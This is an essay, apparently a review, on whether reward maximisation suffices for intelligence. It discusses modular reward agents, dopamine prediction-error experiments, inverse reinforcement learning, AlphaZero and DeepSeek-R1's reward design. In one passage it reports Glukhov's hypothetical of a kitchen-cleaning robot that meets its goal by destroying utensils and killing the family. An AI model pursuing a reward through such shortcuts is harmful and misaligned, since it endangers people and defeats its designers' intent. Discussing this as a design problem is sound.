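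The single-reward agent used one neural network and received the reduction in its combined drive as its reward. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need, and each network received a reward based on that need alone. All four networks had the same information about the surroundings and the body. The agent added up the four networks' values for each possible move and usually took the move with the highest total. The two agents had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million, and the same discount factor, which the researchers had chosen because it worked best for the single-reward agent.

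The agents differed in three ways:

- **Exploration.** Learners of this type usually begin with random moves and gradually make fewer of them. The single-reward agent did better when this period was longer, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single-reward agents, or better, with almost no such period.
- **Speed.** The modular agent was the first to hold its bodily levels steady. The single-reward agent overshot the setpoints and took longer to settle.
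- **Disturbance.** Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one bodily level at 20, far above anything the agents had met. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady. The single-reward agent's other levels moved away from their setpoints and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modular agent explores without being explicitly programmed to, because its different needs send it to different places. When the agent goes to a food source, for example, the network for water learns about a part of the grid that it would not have chosen to visit.

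*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reported a larger set of simulations, in which modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped better with changing environments. They were also still better at keeping their bodies stable as the number of needs grew. The paper attributed these advantages to the built-in exploration and to a more efficient representation of the task.

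### Efficiency and sufficiency

A reward is *sufficient* for an ability if some learner could acquire the ability from it, given enough experience. It is *efficient* if the learner needs little experience, memory or computation. The differences in exploration and speed are about efficiency, because the single-reward agent also learned the task. When Dulberg and colleagues tested that agent with a range of setpoints, it reliably came close to each by the end of training.

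The disturbance looks more like a case where a single reward was not enough, since the single-reward agent never clearly recovered. But the formula for its reward may be part of the reason. With the exponents in this experiment, the combined drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. If one need improves from a deviation of 2 to 1 while the others are at their setpoints, the reward is √16 − √1 = 3. Once another level is stuck 15 units from its setpoint, the same improvement gives a reward of √(15⁴ + 16) − √(15⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.03. The agent therefore lost nearly all its reward for looking after the other three needs.

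The modular agent's reward for that improvement stayed at 3. The sum of the four modular rewards would be a scalar reward without this weakness, so a fairer test of separate learning would compare the modular agent with a single-reward agent that received this sum.

Silver and colleagues make no claim about efficiency in their main hypothesis, but efficiency matters in evolution because a rat that takes too long to find water will die. Evolution could favour separate rewards because they help a limited learner to do better. The best reward for Singh and colleagues' simulated animals depended on thirst as well as food for the same reason. Dulberg and colleagues judged both agents by one number, the average total deviation from the setpoints. Their modular agent shows that learning from several rewards can be a good way to improve a single score.

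### When a bad song should be rewarding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a harder case in *Reward Is Not Enough*, a 2021 essay replying to Silver and colleagues. A young bird has to learn to sing and also decide how much time to spend practising instead of looking for food. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song is better. The part that chooses between practice and foraging should get more reward for practising when the song is worse, because a poor singer needs more practice.

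Suppose the bird's brain scores each song from 0 to 10:

| Song quality | Reward for the song circuit | Reward for practising | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

If the brain added the two rewards and broadcast the sum, the total would be 10 no matter how well the bird sang, so neither part could learn anything from the quality of the song.

Byrnes considers other single rewards. A reward for improvement would be small when a bird was improving slowly, even though the bird should keep practising. A reward for the idea of becoming a good singer would require a thought that most birds probably can't have. He concludes that the two parts of the brain need different reward signals, and says that this solution evolved. Gadagkar and colleagues' recordings from zebra finches support the half of his proposal about the song circuit, but they don't show a signal that makes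 practice more rewarding when the song is poor.

One delayed reward could still produce both incentives. Suppose winning a mate next spring is worth 100 and an hour of foraging is worth 10 now. Practice that would raise a poor singer's chance of mating from 20% to 60% is worth 40, so that bird should practise. Practice that would raise a good singer's chance from 85% to 90% is worth only 5, so that bird should look for food. The same reward favours singing well, since good songs attract mates. But it would be hard for the bird to work out which of its thousands of notes affected its chance of mating months later. Byrnes claims only that a single reward is not *feasible* here, so the birdsong case is also about efficiency.

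He also argues that some parts of the brain should not learn from reward at all. Suppose a camper wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If his whole brain changed to make this experience less likely, he might go camping less often, but he might also stop opening his eyes at strange sounds, or stop recognising spiders. Perception works better if it learns to predict sensory input. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes engineered systems that divide learning in this way, in which perception and memory learn by predicting sensory data, while reward trains the part that controls action.

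Byrnes thinks this leaves Silver and colleagues with a dilemma. If by reward they mean evolutionary fitness, it is trivially true that maximising it produced perception and language. If they mean a reward the animal receives during its life, he considers their claims mostly false for biology, because brains also learn by prediction and from additional reward signals. But a third possibility fits Sutton's distinction between the problem and its solution. A squirrel's eyesight could develop entirely through prediction and still be useful because it helps the squirrel keep hunger down. That claim is not trivial, since an ability could turn out to have no such use, and it does not require every part of the brain to learn from the same reward.

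## Which experiments could count for or against the hypothesis?

Findings about how brains learn bear on the reward-is-enough hypothesis only indirectly. What they mean for it depends on which of these accounts of the brain they support:

| Account | What the animal learns from | What researchers should find | Could the hypothesis survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single need | One number that tracks one need, such as hunger | Other goods matter only if they help to meet that need | Yes |
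| Combined reward | One number that covers several needs | Outcomes of equal value teach the animal the same things | Yes |
| Separate rewards | One number per need, combined only at choice | Swapping food for water of equal value still produces learning | Yes, unless it requires a scalar reward in the brain |
| No maximising | Habits, rules or predictions that serve no overall reward | The animal keeps making choices that cost it reward, even with long practice in natural surroundings | Only if such choices are exceptions |

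The single-need account matches Silver and colleagues' example of a squirrel that pursues only satiation. It is easy to reject as a description of real animals, because a well-fed but thirsty rat will work for water. Rejecting it doesn't count against the hypothesis, which fits the combined-reward account equally well because Silver and colleagues allow one reward to cover several needs.

Separate rewards would be more awkward for the hypothesis. Vamplew and colleagues point out that Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases and prefer the general aim of maximising cumulative reward. If most brains kept their rewards separate, those cases would be the norm in nature. The main hypothesis could still be true, though, because an animal's abilities might exist because they raise some overall total.

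A brain that stores no values for its actions may still maximise reward. An actor-critic learner stores no such values either, and it can find the best policy under what Hayden and Niv call reasonable conditions. Evidence that animals do not maximise reward therefore has to come from their behaviour, such as the choices that lost people money or points in Palminteri's experiment. Even that evidence may not settle the question, because a rule for choosing that fails in a laboratory may work well in ordinary life.

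### Are outcomes of equal value interchangeable?

If all learning depends on a single reward signal, two outcomes of equal value should have the same effect on learning. Psychologists can test this with a procedure called *blocking*. An animal first learns that a cue predicts a reward. The experimenter then adds a second cue and gives the same reward. The animal usually learns little about the second cue, because it already expects the reward. If the experimenter also changes the reward when adding the second cue, the animal may learn about that cue, which is called *unblocking*.

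Suppose a squirrel has learned that a forked branch predicts one hazelnut, worth 10 as food. It then finds a scratch mark next to the branch, and one of four things follows. The errors depend on what the squirrel's brain predicts:

| What follows | Error in combined reward | Errors in food and water | Errors in the number of hazelnuts, acorns and berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazelnut | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
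| Two hazelnuts | +10 | +10, 0 | +1, 0, 0 |
| An acorn worth 10 as food | 0 | 0, 0 | −1, +1, 0 |
| A berry worth 10 as water | 0 | −10, +10 | −1, 0, +1 |

If the squirrel learns about the scratch mark when an acorn replaces the hazelnut, not all of its learning depends on one number. This would show that the squirrel predicts what will arrive as well as how good it will be, but not that food and water are separate rewards. Neuroscientists call a mistake about what will arrive a *sensory prediction error*.

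*Orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to ‘valueless’ Pavlovian cues during unblocking* (2014) describes an experiment of this kind with six rats. The rats learned that an odour predicted two drops of chocolate or vanilla milk. The researchers then followed that odour with one of three new ones, which signalled the same milk, more milk, or the other flavour. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex came to respond even to odours that signalled no change in value. In a similar procedure, Chang and colleagues found that rats did not learn from a change of flavour if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons when the change occurred.

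### Dopamine neurons and a change of flavour

Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the amount of a reward or its flavour (*Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features*, 2017). Neurons that signalled the usual errors in predicting the amount also responded when only the flavour changed. *Hot off the press* (2018), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, where some of the researchers worked, described errors in predicting value as a special case of a more general error signal.

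*Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analyses a variant of the task more fully. Rats smelled an odour that indicated which of two wells to visit, and received one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. The researchers then changed the number of drops or the flavour. They checked in two ways that the rats valued both flavours equally. The rats moved faster for three drops than for one, but equally fast for either flavour, and they showed no preference when offered a bottle of each.

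The researchers identified 30 probable dopamine neurons in seven rats. On average, these neurons fired less when drops were missing and more when extra drops arrived or the flavour changed. The researchers could tell which flavour had replaced which from the pattern across all 30 neurons, but not from a single neuron's response. The pattern held this information only just after a drop whose flavour had changed, and only in the first ten trials or so. The information disappeared once the rats were used to the new flavour, as it should if the neurons signal a mistaken prediction and not the taste itself.

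Stalnaker and colleagues found something similar in brain scans of 23 people who learned which pictures predicted sweet or savoury food smells. The smells were equally pleasant. When the researchers switched them without warning, a program correctly identified the new smell from midbrain activity about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better than chance on the following trials.

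These results count against the idea that dopamine carries only a scalar error in value. They are weaker evidence for separate rewards. If grape and tropical punch each had their own reward signal, a neuron for grape should fire more when grape arrives unexpectedly and less when tropical punch replaces it. Instead, the neurons that responded more to one change also tended to respond more to the other. This looks more like a shared response to surprise that also carries some information about flavour.

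One rival explanation is that surprise is itself rewarding. A new flavour would then be worth slightly more than a familiar one at first, and a scalar error would rise with every change of flavour. Preference tests between two familiar flavours cannot rule this out, because they do not measure the value of an unexpected switch.

Another possibility is that dopamine signals when the rest of the brain should learn but not what it should learn. Stalnaker and colleagues call this a *permissive* signal and contrast it with an *instructive* one, which would specify what the animal got wrong. The flavour information in their recordings could make the signal instructive, but they did not test whether any other region uses it. A reviewer asked how their proposal fits with experiments in which researchers stimulate many dopamine neurons at once. This should disrupt any pattern across the neurons, yet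 animals still learn about the particular reward that arrives. Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that signals from the event itself may partly restore the pattern.

Timing is another possible explanation. For *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) trained eight rats to expect flavoured milk 3 seconds after entering a well, and a drop of water at 5 seconds. They then delivered the milk after only half a second, sometimes in the usual flavour and sometimes in another that the rats liked equally. They analysed 120 probable dopamine neurons.

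When the early milk had the usual flavour, the neurons did not pause at 3 seconds, as if the rats had realised that their milk had already come. When it had the other flavour, the neurons paused the first time, firing about 0.8 fewer spikes per second than on later trials. The rats seem to have treated the early milk as a bonus and still expected the usual milk. The researchers concluded that dopamine neurons draw on several separate predictions, including what will arrive and when.

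A single reward could produce that pause, because a rat that expects milk and gets none has an ordinary negative error. The same reasoning might explain the response to a new flavour. Suppose a squirrel expects a hazelnut worth 10, finds an acorn worth 10, and thinks the hazelnut is still to come. With γ = 0.9, its error is 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 9, even though the two nuts are worth the same. When no hazelnut appears, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. Researchers could test this explanation by changing a flavour and checking for a pause when the expected one fails to arrive.

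A clearer test of separate rewards would introduce a new cue while replacing food with water of equal value, then change the animal's needs. If the animal learned from two separate errors, one for the missing food and one for the unexpected water, the cue should become more attractive when the animal is thirsty and less attractive when it is hungry. But an animal that had learned to expect water after the cue could behave the same way by working out what water is worth to it now, so this behavior alone wouldn't show that the brain uses separate rewards.

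### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested how quickly a cue's value can change. They gave 12 rats at least 50 lessons in which a lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution (about three times as salty as seawater) into the rat's mouth. A second lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever.

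The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. Nearly all the rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third one. When the researchers repeated the test several days later, after the rats' sodium had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

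The rats had not yet tasted the salt in their new state, so they could not have learned from experience that it was now good. A learner that stored only one value for the lever would have stayed away until it tasted salt again. Two other kinds of learner would have approached at once. Suppose each squirt adds 3 units of salt to the body, and the drugs leave the rat 4 units short:

| Learner | Value of the salt lever, normal rat | Value at first sight, salt-deprived rat |
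|---|---|---|
| One stored value | −3 | −3 |
| Separate value for salt, weighted by need | −1 × 3 = −3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Prediction of the outcome, judged by one combined drive | 0 − 3 = −3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

*Reward Bases*, by Millidge and colleagues, uses the second method to explain the result. The third method, planning with a built-in drive function, needs only a scalar reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses a drive function to model how the effect of a salty taste depends on the body's need for sodium. The salt experiment is therefore strong evidence against a single stored value, but it does not show whether rewards are combined or separate.

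Robinson and Berridge prefer an explanation in which the brain adjusts a cue's learned value when the animal meets the cue again. In their model, the brain adds log κ (kappa) to the learned value, where κ depends on the brain's current state. In a normal rat κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the value stays the same. If the learned value is −3 and κ rises to 1,000, the new value is −3 + 6.9 = 3.9. If the same κ applied to every cue, the sugar lever should also have become more attractive, unless the rats already liked it as much as they could. It did not. If κ applies only to salt, the model resembles one that has separate rewards with a weight for each need.

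They argue that the rats used a memory of the salty taste, not a memory of how good it had been. Earlier experiments support this. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), salt-deprived rats drank a bitter or sour liquid that experimenters had once mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any.

Robinson and Berridge cite other experiments that fit less well. Rats deprived of salt had to taste it again in that state before they would perform an action that had previously produced it. If one planner with one drive function controlled all behaviour, actions should have gained value as quickly as cues. The brain may therefore have at least two systems for estimating value, and only one of them may respond immediately to a new need. Both systems could still use the same reward.

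It is also unclear how much the result reveals about dopamine. In a separate group of rats, salt deprivation combined with the lever raised a marker of neural activity more than fourfold in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce rats' appetite for salt, although their dopamine neurons responded to salt differently when the rats lacked sodium.

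### Stimulating one reward channel

Recordings show which signals occur, but not what an animal learns from them. Researchers could find out by exciting only the dopamine neurons that respond to one kind of reward. Most experiments so far have excited many dopamine neurons together, with puzzling results.

In one study that Stalnaker and colleagues discuss, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrived, and rats learned about a new cue that they would otherwise have ignored. The rats responded less to the cue after the researchers made that reward less desirable, so the stimulation had taught them which reward was coming, not just that something good was coming. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) tested whether stimulation also gives a cue value of its own. Rats could press levers to see cues, as animals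 often do when a cue has become valuable. Pairing a cue with a burst of dopamine did not give it this value.

Animals do work for dopamine stimulation in other experiments, so the result depends on the method. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) reports that the way rats represent the stimulation depends on its frequency. Its blocking experiment could be a model for a more selective test. Rats learned that one light predicted sugar pellets and another predicted grain pellets. The researchers then added a sound to each light and stimulated dopamine neurons for one second as one of the rewards arrived.

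To separate the accounts, researchers could use food and water as the rewards and excite only the neurons for food, but do so when *water* arrives. The rats would be somewhat hungry and thirsty during training. Later the researchers would test their response to the new sound when they were only hungry or only thirsty:

| What the extra burst does | Attractive to a hungry rat? | Attractive to a thirsty rat? |
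|---|---|---|
| Adds to one value for the sound | Yes | Yes |
| Adds to the sound's food value only | Yes | No |
| Tells the brain to learn about whatever has just arrived | No | Yes |

The result in the first row would favour a combined reward if the rats did not store a different value for each bodily state. The result in the second row would be good evidence for separate rewards, because the rats would behave as if the sound predicted food even though it had come with water. Recordings alone could not show this. The result in the third row would support a permissive signal but would not show how many rewards there are.

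The main difficulty is finding neurons to stimulate, because most monkey dopamine neurons seem to carry a combined error signal for food and juice. Fruit flies would be easier to study because their dopamine neurons are more specialised.

### How much would one signal prove?

If all of these experiments pointed to a single combined reward, a reader could use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their confidence in the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

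Someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that the hypothesis is true. If it is true, they think there is a 0.4 chance that the brain has a single reward signal. The chance isn't higher because an animal's abilities could serve reward without any such signal, and Sutton himself doubted that animals have one. If the hypothesis is false, they put the chance at 0.3, because evolution might still combine needs into one signal to help animals choose between food and water. After the discovery, the probability of the hypothesis is

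(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57.

If researchers searched thoroughly and found no such signal, the probability would fall only to about 0.46. The same discovery could have a much greater effect on a narrower claim, that the animal learns from a scalar reward:

| Claim | Chance of a single signal if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after finding one | Probability after ruling one out |
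|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is enough for intelligence | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| The animal learns from a scalar reward | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

How much a finding changes the odds on the hypothesis depends on the ratio of the two chances. In the first row the ratio is 4 to 3, so the finding raises even odds to only 4 to 3. Eight independent discoveries of this strength would raise them to about 10 to 1. But finding the same signal in eight species of mammal would not count as eight independent discoveries, because the species could have inherited it from a common ancestor.

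A defender of the hypothesis could choose different probabilities. If a single reward signal were very likely under the hypothesis and very unlikely otherwise, finding one would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. But the defender would have to explain why evolution would be unlikely to build such a signal unless reward were enough for intelligence.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If finding a reward signal can't settle the question, researchers might instead try to infer the reward from behaviour, a problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and suggested that the method could reveal what a natural system is maximising.

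The difficulty is that many rewards fit any policy. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every step of an endless task, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Other rewards differ in meaning but happen to favour the same actions. Suppose a squirrel goes to the oaks every day and never to the stream. Three possible rewards fit what it does, but they make different predictions if an experimenter moves all the acorns to the stream:

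| Reward | Acorns under the oaks | Acorns at the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each acorn eaten | Oaks | Stream |
| 1 for each day under an oak | Oaks | Oaks |
| 0 whatever happens | Either | Either |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that changes of this kind can remove most of the uncertainty. They study agents that choose partly at random but favor better actions, so the frequency of each choice shows how much better one action is than another. Observing such an agent with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant. Even perfect data from one environment with one discount factor would not be enough.

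To test whether an animal maximises a particular reward, researchers would estimate the reward in one setting and use it to predict the animal's behaviour in another. The test rules nothing out if they may change the reward after seeing the result. Hayden and Niv warn of this problem in research on value. They argue that if value can depend on whatever the animal has just seen or chosen, it can explain any choice and adds no information beyond a list of recent events and choices.

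Suppose a squirrel consistently prefers acorns to hazelnuts, hazelnuts to beechnuts, and beechnuts to acorns. No fixed values for the nuts would produce these preferences. But someone could say that an acorn is worth more next to a hazelnut than next to a beechnut, and the squirrel would again count as maximising reward. So there can be evidence for the no-maximising account only if the reward is fixed.

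Even a clear failure could show only that the squirrel does not maximise the reward researchers proposed, or that it does so badly. The reward-is-enough hypothesis would be in doubt only if no plausible reward could explain why the squirrel has its abilities.

### Is the hypothesis too vague to test?

The psychologist Herbert Roitblat thinks the hypothesis cannot be refuted because it is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" (TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence*, 2021). He argues that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at those goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to a Molière joke in which a student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

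Sutton came close to accepting part of this charge when he said in his AIhub interview that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent, "almost by definition". If that were the whole hypothesis, no experiment could count against it.

The prediction that a simple reward will lead to abilities that nobody specified is not true by definition. Silver and colleagues illustrate it with a robot whose only goal is to keep a kitchen clean. They say it would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things go, understand conversation well enough to predict future mess, and persuade children to make less of it. A defender can therefore ask critics to judge the hypothesis by this prediction.

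Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, disputes the example in a 2022 paper, *Reward Is Not Enough*, which has the same main title as Byrnes's essay. He points out that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils and killing the family. He is mainly concerned that designers would have to add rules to prevent this. But his scenario also raises a problem for the prediction about abilities, because a robot that removed every source of mess would not need to understand conversation or get on with children.

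Silver and colleagues could reply that a suitable environment would rule out such shortcuts. This is reasonable if they describe the environment in advance, but the claim becomes circular again if they call an environment rich enough only after the expected abilities have appeared. A fair test would specify the reward, the environment and the abilities before the learner starts, without building the abilities into the reward or the learner's design. It would also need to measure the abilities themselves. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* makes the related suggestion that future work should examine whether reward can produce the right attributes of cognition and not only the right behaviour.

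Such a test would also have to address Roitblat's objection that reward selects among things an agent can already do, but something else has to supply them. A mouse in a dark cave does not learn to fly and use sonar, however much it would gain. In bats, mutations supplied the variation over a very long time. This counts against the idea that reward can produce an ability without suitable raw material. It counts less against the claim that bats have sonar because it helps them get food, since that claim is about what sonar is for.

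Even that claim could be false for some abilities. Roitblat cites Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticised biologists for assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces between its arches. Artists decorated them, but they exist only because arches that meet leave gaps. Some mental abilities may likewise be by-products of others.

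Brain research could help to identify abilities that do not serve reward. If an ability serves reward, animals that lose it should do worse in their natural environment, at least in the long run. Researchers could test this if they could switch off one ability in squirrels without affecting anything else. If these squirrels found as much food, avoided as many hawks and raised as many young as other squirrels over many seasons, that would be evidence that the ability did not serve any of the rewards that Silver and colleagues suggest for a squirrel. One such ability would be a small exception, but the hypothesis would be much less plausible if the same were true of language or social intelligence. The experiment would have to run for a long time, because an ability that seems useless in most years might save a squirrel's life in a drought.

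## Do AI systems trained by reward test the hypothesis better than brains do?

Engineers know an artificial agent's reward because they wrote it, whereas researchers have to infer a squirrel's reward from its behavior. Engineers can also change the reward more precisely than any neuroscientist can change a rat's, then train the agent again and compare the results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), for example, describes training a language model to write mathematical proofs using a borrowed reward formula. The original formula also gave credit for the model's analysis of its own work, but the researchers removed that part by setting its weight to zero.

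Artificial agents test what reward can produce more directly than brains do, but they are a weaker test of Silver and colleagues' claim about animals. An AI that developed language from reward alone would show that reward can be enough for language, but people might still have acquired it in some other way.

### One number on a game board

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the classic example of one scalar reward producing many skills. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play, with the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. Its only reward was for the result at the end of each game. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was better at chess than Stockfish, a champion program that relied on human experts' knowledge. The fully trained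 AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. During training it also discovered the 12 openings that people play most often.

AlphaZero relied on more than reward. Its designers also built in a search procedure, and because it had the exact rules of the game, it could try out thousands of continuations before each move. A squirrel has no exact rules for how a winter will unfold, so it can't plan for one in the same way.

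AlphaZero's skills were also narrow. The researchers trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. This is consistent with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which predicts broad abilities only in a rich environment, because an agent that only plays chess has no use for language or social skills. But AlphaZero therefore could not test the most controversial part of the hypothesis. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge that agents of this type never progressed from simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones.

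### Text first, reward second

The AI systems that did become general, the large language models behind modern chatbots, begin with *pre-training*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Reinforcement learning comes later.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published detailed accounts of this process for models that anyone can download. DeepSeek's are *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Moonshot's are *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026). DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

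| Model | Learning by prediction | Learning from reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 trillion tokens | Correct answers, format, helpfulness, safety and consistent language |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion tokens | Results that a program can check, plus the model's own critiques of its work |
| Kimi K2.5 | Text and images together | Tasks with text and images |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 32 trillion tokens | Different rewards for separate specialist models |

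DeepSeek's experiment with an early version, R1-Zero, comes closest to isolating the effect of reward. The researchers took a pre-trained model and went straight to reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. The learning rule had four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question.
2. A program gave each answer a reward for a correct result and another, with equal weight, for the right format.
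3. The rule subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers from each reward and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards varied.
4. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, so only correctness affects the reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

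During training, R1-Zero's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The researchers had not directly rewarded any of these habits.

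The finished R1 had a more complicated reward. R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the researchers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. For three invented answers to a mathematics question, leaving out format, the sum would work like this:

| Answer | Correctness | Language | Reward |
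|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, half in the wrong language | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, all in the right language | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, all in the right language | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The designers had two objectives, but the learning rule used only the last column. This fits Silver and colleagues' description of scalar reward, in which one number covers several aims.

DeepSeek-V4 moved partly away from this approach. Its designers trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own reward. They then trained a final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists, matching whichever was relevant to the task. This replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, and the designers say it avoids the loss of performance that mixing often causes. Like Dulberg and colleagues' results with simulated animals, this suggests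 that separate rewards can be more efficient, but not that a single reward would be insufficient.

For tasks without a checkable answer, V4's designers also replaced conventional scalar reward models with an AI judge that reasons about written criteria. The reward is still a single number, because the learning rule needs one score for each answer.

### How much of this was due to reward?

R1-Zero supports part of the hypothesis. A simple reward for correct answers led to useful habits that nobody had specified, much as Silver and colleagues would expect. But this result doesn't show that reward *alone* is enough, because the model had already learned a great deal from text.

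Under the learning rule, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong and have the same format, because they all get the same reward. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. For a model that succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.0016%. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that pre-training on text full of mathematics and code allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. This fits Roitblat's objection that something other than reward has to supply the abilities that reward selects.

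DeepSeek's failures support the same conclusion. When the researchers tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the models did not meaningfully improve at competition mathematics and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

Another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math, did benefit from reinforcement learning, so size was not the whole explanation. After this training it scored 22.3% on the same competition, while the version its makers had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. Qwen2-Math came out before the first AI models trained to reason at length, so it could not have learned its strategies from their answers. This strengthens the case that reward can produce new ways of reasoning in a model that already has some mathematical ability.

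A robotics experiment in *R^3* (2026) more systematically varied how many examples a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. One copy was trained on a full set, another on a quarter of it, and a third on none. Copies that had seen more examples tended to earn more reward afterwards. Even the third copy began as a pre-trained language model, so none of the three learned from reward alone.

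Defenders of the hypothesis would make it trivial if they counted each correctly predicted token as a reward, because the reward would be for exactly the ability in question. A better defence is that pre-training copies abilities that reward produced earlier, since people wrote the text and may have developed language and mathematics in pursuit of their own rewards. This may be right, but it assumes that the hypothesis is true of people, so it can't also be evidence for the hypothesis.

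Silver and colleagues noted the recent successes of next-word prediction in language, but thought it might not produce broader abilities, such as talking with a purpose in a particular situation. The later models don't settle whether they were right, because those models learned from both prediction and reward. They do show that a machine can learn much of its language before it receives any reward. This is evidence against reward being the only practical source of language, but not against language being useful for getting reward. R1-Zero used the language it already had to earn more reward once training with reward began.

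The conjecture that a powerful reinforcement learner in a complex environment would arrive at general intelligence is still largely untested, because these laboratories took a different route. David Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try the direct route. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that backs the company, hopes such a system could rediscover language and science, but this is still a prediction. Success would be much better evidence for the conjecture than any language model, though failure would be harder to interpret, since the environment might have been too simple or the training too short.

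### Combining signals from the world

Silver and Sutton argue in a 2025 essay that AI will soon learn mostly from its own experience, because it is running out of useful human data. They give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. If an expert scores a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, the agent can never discover a better recipe whose merits the expert wouldn't recognise, but it can if the reward comes from someone who has eaten the cake. They call rewards based on consequences *grounded*, and list dozens of possible sources, including exam results, profit, energy use, hunger and pain.

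They repeat the argument that one such signal might be enough for broad intelligence, but acknowledge that pursuing a single signal doesn't seem to produce an AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, selects or combines signals to suit the user's goal, and still outputs a scalar reward.

Suppose a user asks for help getting fit, and the network begins by giving exercise and sleep equal weight. The user then complains of exhaustion, and the network triples the weight on sleep:

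| Plan | Change in exercise | Change in sleep | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | +6 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gentle training | +2 | +1 | 3 | 5 |

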